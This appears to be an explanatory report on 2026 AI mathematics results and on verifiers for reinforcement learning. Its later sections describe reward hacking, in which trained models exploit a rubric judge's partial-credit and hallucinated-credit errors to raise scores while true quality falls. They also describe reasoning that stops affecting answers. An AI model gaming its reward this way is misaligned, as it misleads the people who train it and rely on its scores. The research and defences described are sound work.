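Research problems are a better test than competition problems if they really are open. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had instead found solutions that were already in the literature, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

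The next results were new. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a company statement that the tokens needed to find solutions to all ten problems cost about $2,000. People then worked with the same model to turn the arguments into papers.

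A much more expensive result came in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, one of the versions the prize rules accept. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once, each a copy of an internal model that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages to the others in its group. They had a proof after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it.

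OpenAI's staff made several of the decisions that led to this result. They told some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents settled a similar question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler proof. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the others.

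The Navier–Stokes work produced roughly 130 billion tokens of output, or about 13 million per agent. OpenAI used 300 billion tokens on all the problems it tried, which Willison calculated would cost $15 million at the public price for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million.

### The October release

OpenAI's next release makes it hard to attribute the new proofs to sheer quantity of computation, because most of its results did not need 10,000 agents. On October 6, the company published 722 papers on 372 open problems, after giving the model about 4,000 problems to try. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a service that anyone can buy. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single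 prompt to a single agent.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, analysed the release:

| Measure | October release |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a published result | 372 |
| Fully solved | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved in special cases | 27% of the 372 |
| Complete proof in Lean | 42% of the 372 |
| Counterexamples | 78 of the 372, or 21% |
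| Rough cost per result | $100 to $1,000 |

The model thus produced a result on about 9% of the problems it tried and a full solution to about 6%. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share with formal proofs lower, at about a third. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others when Leech and colleagues wrote. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research at this level.

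Only a fifth of these results were counterexamples, so a search for counterexamples can't account for most of them. Such a search can take little mathematical insight, because a program may need only to generate a great many graphs and test each one to refute a claim about all graphs.

Some of these problems were already well known. Leech and colleagues report that the proofs solve 90 (18%) of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, and they rate at least three of the results at the level of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject. AI models ranked the 500 problems, so the list is only a rough guide to what mathematicians consider important.

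### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lies on the vertical line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

AI systems approached the Riemann hypothesis in stages. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which excludes a quarter of the strip where zeros off the line could have been. OpenAI says that this proof didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean it needed far more than three hours of computation. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released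 a proof of the full hypothesis, made with Claude.

Alpöge published the proof as a Lean library of 17 million lines, probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Within a day, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, had certified the proof. According to their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026), two independent tools confirmed that the library proves exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and several separately written checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. Another checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes, according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean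 proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The division of labour between Alpöge and Claude is harder to measure. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Alpöge describes choosing to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and steering the work towards the right analogy in the full problem. By Alpöge's account, Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge near the end. The proof is based on Sergei Stepanov's argument for a related problem. One step in that argument, called multiplicity, has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. The ideas from the simpler setting led Alpöge and Claude to try imitating this step with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested that the chain's length should be the square root of the length of the sum under study, which Alpöge gives as one of tens of examples of Claude's contributions.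 Claude therefore contributed important ideas to an approach that Alpöge had chosen.

### What else could have produced the proofs

These proofs are correct, and they show that AI systems can now do mathematics that nobody had done before. Attributing the proofs to reinforcement learning requires ruling out other causes, and the developers have published little that would help with this.

| Result | What the developer said about training |
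|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 2024 | A full account of each stage, in *Nature* |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model, 2025 | General-purpose reinforcement learning, without details |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | A new model in training since August 28, with no method named |
| October release, 2026 | Nothing about the training method in the announcement |

Leech and colleagues note that, for the October results, OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten problems. Alpöge's remarks in Mowshowitz's account are about mathematical ideas, not how Anthropic trained Claude. The Lean certificates don't show how a model was trained either, because they establish only that a proof is valid, however it was found. In the Navier–Stokes case, the Lean check came after the agents had finished, so it isn't evidence that the model had trained with Lean as a verifier.

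Better pretraining is one possible cause. A larger base model, or one with more mathematics in its training text, might write, often enough to be useful, proofs that earlier models would almost never have written. The Navier–Stokes announcement gives one hint against this. By September 1, four days after it began training the new model, OpenAI had seen what it calls a "step change" in performance. That is a short time to pretrain a leading model from scratch, so the company may have been putting an existing model through a later stage, such as reinforcement learning. This is a guess from two dates, and "training" could mean several things.

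Another candidate is computation at the time of use. Suppose each independent attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof. One agent will almost certainly fail, but 10,000 agents will succeed with probability

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-4})^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

A base model could in principle benefit in the same way if somebody checked all its attempts. The October results limit how much making many attempts can explain, since an ordinary researcher can afford three hours of ChatGPT Pro. This explanation remains a serious possibility for Navier–Stokes, although the simple formula doesn't describe that case well because the agents shared ideas.

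A proof can also require both reinforcement learning and extra computation. Suppose the base model had a 1 in 100 million chance of finding the proof on each attempt, and reinforcement learning raised that to 1 in 10,000. One attempt by the trained model would then have a 0.01% chance of success, and so would 10,000 attempts by the base model combined. Only 10,000 attempts by the trained model would be likely to find the proof, so it would make no sense to attribute the success to the training alone or the computation alone.

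All of these proofs built on earlier human work. Anthropic says its August result drew on decades of research by mathematicians, and the Navier–Stokes agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Earlier work alone can't explain why so many problems were solved in late 2026, because most of that literature had been available to people for years. But it may explain part of the speed, since each new result gives the next attempt more to build on. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof, for example, starts with an OpenAI result from October 6.

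A more specific worry is that the Navier–Stokes proof drew on unpublished human work. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related problems. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that the two were using a particular method, and OpenAI denied it. OpenAI does say that it began after hearing a rumour about solved Millennium problems, which turned out to concern the two mathematicians, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before publication. However, it could not rule out that de-identified data from the two mathematicians' use of its products had helped to improve its models.

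If that data contained a key idea, the proof would be partly a result of imitation. OpenAI points out that the proofs differ considerably and that even the Euler results differ, since its agents solved the version without an outside force and the two mathematicians solved the version with one. This makes direct copying unlikely. Even so, a rumour that someone has solved a famous problem is useful, because it suggests that the problem is worth spending millions of dollars of computation on.

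Reinforcement learning probably contributed. OpenAI's researchers credited it for the Olympiad model a year earlier, the company had good reason to keep using it, and AlphaProof shows that such training can work for formal proofs. But we can't tell from the public record whether the jump between 2025 and 2026 came mostly from more reinforcement learning, better base models or cheaper computation.

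### A comparison that would separate the causes

The developers could test whether reinforcement learning made the difference. They have the base models, the later versions and the list of about 4,000 problems, and Lean can check the answers without a human judge. The main test would give the same problems and the same total number of tokens to two versions of one model, one trained with reinforcement learning and one without it.

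A raw base model may fail simply because it doesn't follow instructions, use tools or write Lean in the required form, so the version without reinforcement learning should first get worked examples or some fine-tuning. People would have to write the demonstrations, since training on another model's outputs could indirectly pass on the effects of that model's reinforcement learning.

It would also have to cover all 4,000 problems. Testing only the 372 with published results would favour the trained model, because a problem is on that list only if that model made progress on it. If failures cost about as much as successes, the rough costs from Leech and colleagues imply that one pass over all 4,000 problems would cost between $400,000 and $4 million for each version. The upper figure is less than the Navier–Stokes proof would have cost at public prices.

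If the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 200 problems and the version without it solved 150, reinforcement learning would have made only a modest difference, and most of the success would be due to pretraining and computation. If the totals were 200 and 5, reinforcement learning would have mattered a great deal at that budget, though the weaker version might still catch up with more attempts, as the smaller base models did on competition problems. Running the weaker version with ten times the computation on a random sample of the problems would show how quickly it was catching up.

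Applying the same reinforcement learning to an older base model would show how much pretraining contributed. Giving one agent as many tokens as a group of 100 would show whether having many agents helps, or only having more computation. The influence of unpublished human ideas is harder to test, but a developer could at least use a version of the model whose training data ended before the relevant work began.

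OpenAI may already have some of this evidence. During the Navier–Stokes effort, it switched its agents to a version of the model that had trained for longer. Running both versions on the same problems with equal computation would measure what the extra training added. OpenAI would then only have to say what kind of training it was.

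## What makes a verifier good enough to learn from

Hardly anyone disputes a proof checker's results, and a computer can run the checker millions of times. Most work that people care about has no such check, so reinforcement learning on that work has to rely on other verifiers, which are usually weaker.

A rich verifier is accurate, takes account of most of what matters in the task, and is cheap enough to run on very many attempts. Five properties are worth separating:

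- Accuracy is how often the verdict is right. A false positive is a wrong attempt that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right one that it rejects.
- Breadth is how much of what matters affects the verdict.
- Detail is how much the verdict reveals about what went wrong.
- Cost is the money and time that each check takes.
- Repeatability is whether a trainer can reset the task and run it thousands of times from the same starting point.

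The table gives rough ratings for four kinds of task. The hard conversation might be telling a colleague that their job is at risk.

| | Mathematics with a proof checker | Software with a test suite | Laboratory experiment | Hard conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Very high | High if the tests are good | Medium, since measurements are noisy | Low, since observers disagree |
| Breadth | High for truth, none for interest | Medium, since tests often miss security and readability | Medium, since instruments measure only chosen outcomes | Low, since much of the effect is hidden |
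| Detail | High, down to the failed step | High, down to the failed test | Medium | Low |
| Cost | Seconds or minutes of computing | Seconds or minutes of computing | Often days, plus materials | A person's time, and perhaps months of waiting |
| Repeatability | Complete | Nearly complete | Partial, since samples vary | Almost none, since the other person remembers |

Mathematics and software do well in nearly every row. A laboratory experiment can be fairly accurate and still be a poor source of feedback for training, because a model might need thousands of results and the laboratory might produce ten a week.

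### Repeating a task in bulk

Under Wei's law, how easily an AI can be trained to do a task depends mostly on how easily the results can be checked. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that being able to repeat a task in bulk, which he calls "grindability", matters just as much.

The main example is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary websites and programs. Success is easy to check, for example by seeing whether an item was ordered. Even so, Patel observed that progress had been much slower than in coding. A developer can put a software project into a thousand identical containers and have a thousand agents try to add the same feature, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying to use its checkout. Developers can build copies of popular websites, though Patel describes this as slow and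 labour-intensive. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments within a year.

Models need many attempts to learn because a single success doesn't show which choice caused it. Suppose one way of opening a negotiation raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. Detecting that difference reliably takes roughly 1,600 attempts with each opening. A program can run that many negotiations against a simulated partner in an afternoon, but a political candidate can't rerun an election to compare strategies.

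Computer use is weaker support for the argument than it first appears. Patel also mentions that models see less high-quality visual material in pretraining and that video quickly fills their context, and either could explain the slow progress. He expects computer use to improve a lot once AI can write faithful copies of websites. The argument is stronger for building a business, winning a court case or running a campaign, because the outcomes are clear but take months or years to arrive, and nobody can rerun the same situation with one decision changed.

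### Proofs, answers and tests

Proof checkers, such as the one used to train AlphaProof, give the most certain verdicts. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the intended question.

Answer matching is nearly as reliable when the answer is a single number, but many answers aren't. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple rule could check only 60.3% of real exam questions in mathematics and 45.4% of those across many subjects. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a physics example in which the reference answer for the work done in pushing a box is 4.9 J and a model answered 4.9 N·m. A newton-metre of work is a joule, but a rule-based checker marked the answer wrong.

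Passing unit tests is good evidence that a program works on the tested inputs, but weaker evidence that it works on other inputs. In the Fibonacci exercise described earlier, a function that only stored the few tested outputs would pass.

### Models that compare answers

Ma and colleagues replaced the matching rule with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters. It reads the question, the reference answer and the answer being checked, reasons briefly, and outputs whether the two answers match. On 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, this checker agreed with Gemini 78.7% of the time and the rule 22.2%. The comparison favours the checker because it was trained on Gemini's judgements. The test set also includes only answers that Gemini accepted, so the comparison doesn't measure false positives.

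Training with the better checker made surprisingly little difference. After 120 steps, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic and professional subjects, compared with 58.1% when the rule gave the rewards. On three other sets of tests, the difference was 0.4 to 1.5 points. The rule probably rejected many right answers, but the model could still learn from the ones it accepted.

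In longer training the rule did real harm. Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on growing numbers of exam questions, with rewards from either a rule or a checker model of the same size:

| Training questions | Mathematics, rule | Mathematics, checker | Many subjects, rule | Many subjects, checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2% | 63.4% | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 60,000 | 63.1% | 63.6% | 20.1% | 33.3% |
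| 100,000 | 51.7% | 65.0% | 16.9% | 35.0% |

The rule accepted any answer that contained the reference text, so a response could pass by listing several possibilities. This may explain the decline, but the accuracy figures alone aren't enough to confirm it.

The same 72-billion-parameter model graded the final tests in this experiment and supplied the judgements used to train the checker. Some of the checker's advantage could therefore come from teaching the trained model to produce answers that this grader accepts. But the grader's verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so this probably doesn't explain most of the advantage.

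A checker can also give partial credit if the reward is the probability it assigns to "correct". On the mixed subjects, this raised accuracy from 27.3% to 31.2% with one training algorithm and left it unchanged with another.

### The model's own probability of the answer

A separate checker takes up memory and can make mistakes that the model learns to exploit. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriFree, a method that doesn't use one. The model writes its reasoning $z$ for a question $x$. The trainer then inserts the reference answer $y^*$ and uses the probability the model gives to that answer as the reward.

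If only one string counts as correct, VeriFree has the same goal as ordinary answer checking, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z)}\left[\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}\right] = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z).$$

Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time after a particular piece of reasoning. An answer check would return 1 on 30% of attempts and 0 on the rest. VeriFree returns 0.3 every time, which removes one source of randomness from training. Training with VeriFree raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro from 33.3% to 46.9%, compared with 47.0% when a checker model was used.

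The equality fails when an answer has several correct forms. If the reference is 8/5 and the model would naturally write 1.6, good reasoning can earn a low reward. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reduces this kind of problem by averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of multiplying them, so a single unexpected word, such as a synonym, affects the reward much less. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large, from 0.0063 to 0.0315, but moves the average only from 0.537 to 0.55.

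They also subtract the score $r'$ that the reference answer gets with no reasoning at all:

$$\hat{r} = \mathrm{clip}(r - r', 0, 1).$$

If the answer scores 0.55 after the reasoning and 0.50 without it, the reward is only 0.05, so the model gets little credit for answers it would have guessed anyway.

Yu, Ji and colleagues compared several methods on the base model Qwen2.5-7B, using their own reproduction of VeriFree. The last column averages four general tests and three mathematical ones:

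| Method | Source of the reward | Four general tests | All seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| Rule-based RLVR | matching rule | 54.7 | 52.6 |
| General-Reasoner | checker model | 54.8 | 52.0 |
| VeriFree | product of probabilities | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| RLPR | average probability | 56.1 | 53.6 |

All four methods gained between 8 and 13 points over the base model and finished within about four points of one another. On questions like these, having a usable reward mattered more than which reward was used. Both probability methods still depend on a reference answer, so calling them "verifier-free" is a little misleading. They have no obvious use for tasks like writing a legal argument or a treatment plan, which can be good in many different ways.

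### Rubrics and preference models

A rubric breaks a good response into separate criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a rubric for each training question, usually with a reference answer to work from. A judge, which is another language model, decides whether a response meets each criterion. With weight $w_j$ for criterion $j$, and $c_j$ equal to 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not, the reward is

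$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Checking a final answer is the special case with one criterion.

One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the imbalance too quickly can harm the patient. Suppose a model calculates the 780 correctly and recommends giving all of it, with no warning. The weights below are the ones that Gunjal and colleagues assigned to each category of criterion:

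| Criterion, abridged | Weight | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | not met | not met |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 0.7 | not met | not met |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower, safer dose | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 0.7 | met | met |
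| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | 0.3 | met | met |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too quickly | 0.9 | not met | not met |
| Score | 5.3 in total | 2.0/5.3 = 0.38 | 2.7/5.3 = 0.51 |

The fourth criterion has two parts, and the lenient judge gives credit when an answer meets only the first. Even the strict judge gives this dangerous answer more than a third of the marks. If the other responses in its GRPO group averaged 0.3, training would make the dangerous answer more likely.

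In their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts, and separately on about 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their simplest baseline, Direct-Likert, the judge marked each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In another, Reference-Likert, the judge also had a reference answer. In the best rubric method, the judge used the whole rubric to give each response a single mark from 1 to 10. Models trained this way scored up to 31% higher than those trained with Direct-Likert on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 26.2% would count as 31%. The advantage over Reference-Likert was small.

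A smaller experiment, with 3,500 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts from HealthBench, helps to locate the source of the gain:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

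Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Much of the benefit seems to come from having a good answer to compare with. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses, so the trained models may partly have learned what that judge rewards. This can't explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple choice, but that gain was much smaller.

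Rubrics can also work alongside exact checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment in which combining exact rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone.

Learned preference models, which reinforcement learning from human feedback uses, give the least certain verdicts. They output a single score with no stated criteria. In reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), the model reasons at length before it replies, and a preference model scores the reply. This allows training on open-ended requests that have no reference answer, with human approval as the substitute for correctness. Gunjal and colleagues warn that preference models tend to pick up superficial features, such as length and formatting, and need many comparisons.

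### Right answers without sound reasoning

Even when a model is trained with a perfect answer key, its written reasoning may not affect its answers. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles and exercises, and rewarded it only for its answers. They measured two properties of the reasoning before and after training.

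They measured causal importance by cutting the reasoning off at each token, forcing the model to answer immediately, and comparing the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. If the probability hardly changed wherever they cut, the model had in effect settled on its answer before it started to reason. They measured sufficiency by deleting the answer from the reasoning and giving the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini reached the same answer both times.

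Training improved accuracy overall, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, where 0 means that the reasoning has no effect on the answer. The researchers also trained other copies of the model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these copies did about 5 percentage points better on average than the copies that reasoned first. On the other tasks, the copies that reasoned first did 18 points better.

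This fits the formula from Wen and colleagues given earlier, in which training favours sound reasoning only if it leads to correct answers more often than faulty reasoning does. If the model chooses its answer before it reasons, sound and faulty reasoning are equally likely to accompany a correct answer, so training does not favour sound reasoning.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found two remedies. The first, tested on eight of the worst tasks, was to fine-tune the model on worked explanations from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. With 64 explanations, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. The second was to add either measure to the reward, which improved both measures without lowering accuracy. The problem may be less serious for long proofs and large programs than for short puzzles, because a model usually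 can't guess them without reasoning first.

### How a small error rate swamps rare successes

Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 1% of its attempts, and the verifier accepts every correct attempt and 2% of the wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, the verifier accepts all 100 correct ones and $0.02 \times 9{,}900 = 198$ wrong ones. Only 34% of the rewarded attempts are correct, although the verifier is right 98% of the time.

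With success rate $p$ and false-positive rate $f$, the correct share of accepted attempts is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

| Success rate | Correct share of accepted attempts when $f$ is 2% | Highest $f$ that keeps the correct share at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 11% |
| 10% | 85% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 34% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.011% |

At a success rate of 1%, about two in three of the lone successes that GRPO rewards most strongly would be false.

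How much harm this does depends on which wrong attempts the verifier accepts. Suppose training simply keeps the accepted attempts and teaches the model to copy them perfectly. If the verifier's mistakes are random, the model's true success rate rises from 1% to 34% after one round, then to 96%, then to 99.9%. The share of errors shrinks with each round because a wrong attempt that was accepted once will usually be rejected the next time.

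Now suppose that the 198 false positives all use one trick that the verifier always accepts. After one round, 34% of attempts are correct and 66% use the trick. The verifier accepts all of these attempts, so later rounds change nothing. The measured success rate is 100%, but the true rate stays at 34%.

False negatives do less damage than false positives. A verifier that rejects three quarters of correct attempts but accepts no wrong ones still rewards only correct work, just less often. That may be why the matching rule in the experiment by Ma and colleagues did so little harm. False negatives become a serious problem when successes are already rare, or when the verifier consistently rejects one good way of answering.

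Exact verifiers matter most on problems a model rarely solves, which is where any expansion of its abilities would have to start. A rubric judge that is wrong a few per cent of the time may be good enough to improve a model on problems it already solves half the time, but nearly useless for finding a solution that appears once in a thousand attempts.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well with the verifier without doing what the verifier was meant to measure. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

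$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the response, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases, such as a tendency to favour long answers, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Noise averages out over many attempts, like the random mistakes in the example above. Bias doesn't, so training can raise $J$ by raising $B$.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far this goes. They first compared possible judges with the majority verdict of three leading models on ordinary responses. The table gives false positives as a share of all judgements:

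| Judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 31.0% |

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rewards from either GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used, or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they calculated what share of the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit were rejected by all three leading models. With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards.

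The medical model trained with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, received rising scores from that judge throughout training. But its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

The three leading models can also be wrong, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't treat them as ground truth. But *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias in either judge can only shift that judge's scores by a constant, so it can't make the stronger judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise.

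The model exploited three kinds of judging error, which Mahmoud and colleagues found in similar numbers among 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion, as with the lenient verdict in the bicarbonate example. In 35%, the judge credited something the response never stated, and in 29%, the response only came near the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions.

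A better judge doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three leading models judged the trained model's response better on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubric, but judged the original model's better on 78.4% when they compared the responses without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

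The likely reason is that rubrics mostly reward a response for including things. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, while criteria for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. All seven criteria in the bicarbonate rubric reward including something, so a response could meet every one of them and add three false claims without losing points. The trained models did write longer responses with more incorrect claims. This evidence is correlational, and each setting had only one training run, so it doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline. Adding penalties may not be easy. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%, and they suggest that language models are poor at predicting which mistakes to list.

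Researchers have proposed defences at several stages. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the model never trains against quite the same rubric twice. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell when to stop training. They had the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write them without the rubric. This gap shrank while the model was improving by the leading models' verdicts, and levelled off or widened when that improvement stopped. Within each run, the measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the leading models' scores. It needs no outside judge, but it can't detect a flaw in the rubric itself, because it measures only how far the model has absorbed the rubric.

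## Whether training on mathematics improves other abilities

If skills learned from mathematics transferred to other subjects, developers would not have to build verifiers for law, medicine and most office work. Experiments find some transfer, mostly in subjects the model already knew well from pretraining, but the gain is usually much smaller than from training on the other subject directly.

### New rules for the same game

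The best-known slogan in this debate, that imitation memorises and reinforcement learning generalises, comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested a modest kind of transfer, from one version of a task to another, using Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images. In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. In the other, it had to follow directions through city streets. Each task had a text-only version and a version with images.

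The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The navigation commands changed from compass directions to relative ones, such as "left" and "slightly right". The prompt always stated the current rules. Every model started from the same checkpoint, which already had some supervised fine-tuning, and then got either more of it or reinforcement learning, with equal computation for both. Two further tests kept the rules the same but changed the images.

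| Test | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game in images, new card values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new commands | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation in images, new commands | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards, after training on black ones | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
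| Cities worldwide, after training in New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Reinforcement learning raised every score, though by only 3 to 4 points when the card values changed, while fine-tuning lowered them all. Some of the advantage came from feedback, because the verifier returned a message after a wrong answer and the model could try again. Reinforcement learning added 6.0 points in the text card game with up to ten such rounds, but only 0.5 with one. Every reinforcement learning run failed without imitation training first, because the model rambled so much that the verifier could not find an answer to score.

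The fine-tuned models were at a disadvantage because their examples gave answers without reasoning and their prompts never changed the rules. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) suspected that such models learn to ignore the instructions. They trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and always called the moves up, down, left and right. When the prompt replaced those names with numbers, a fine-tuned Qwen model solved none of the puzzles. When the researchers kept the new prompt but accepted only the old names, the model solved 93%, so it could still play Sokoban but was ignoring the new names.

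They tried two changes to the training data. One gave the moves random names in every example, and the other added worked reasoning. These are the results for the Qwen model:

| Training | Sokoban, moves renamed | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, face cards worth 11 to 13 | Cards, five instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0% | 19% | 6% | 0% |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 92% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
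| Worked reasoning | 73% | 28% | 86% | 26% |
| Worked reasoning, varied prompts | 97% | 40% | 89% | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning | 76% | 10% | 80% | 22% |

With both varied prompts and worked reasoning, imitation beat reinforcement learning in all four columns. Varied prompts fixed the failure on renamed moves but barely helped in the card test that Chu and colleagues had used, where the model also had to calculate with unfamiliar values. Worked reasoning fixed the failure on that test. So the model's ignoring of instructions explains only part of the original result.

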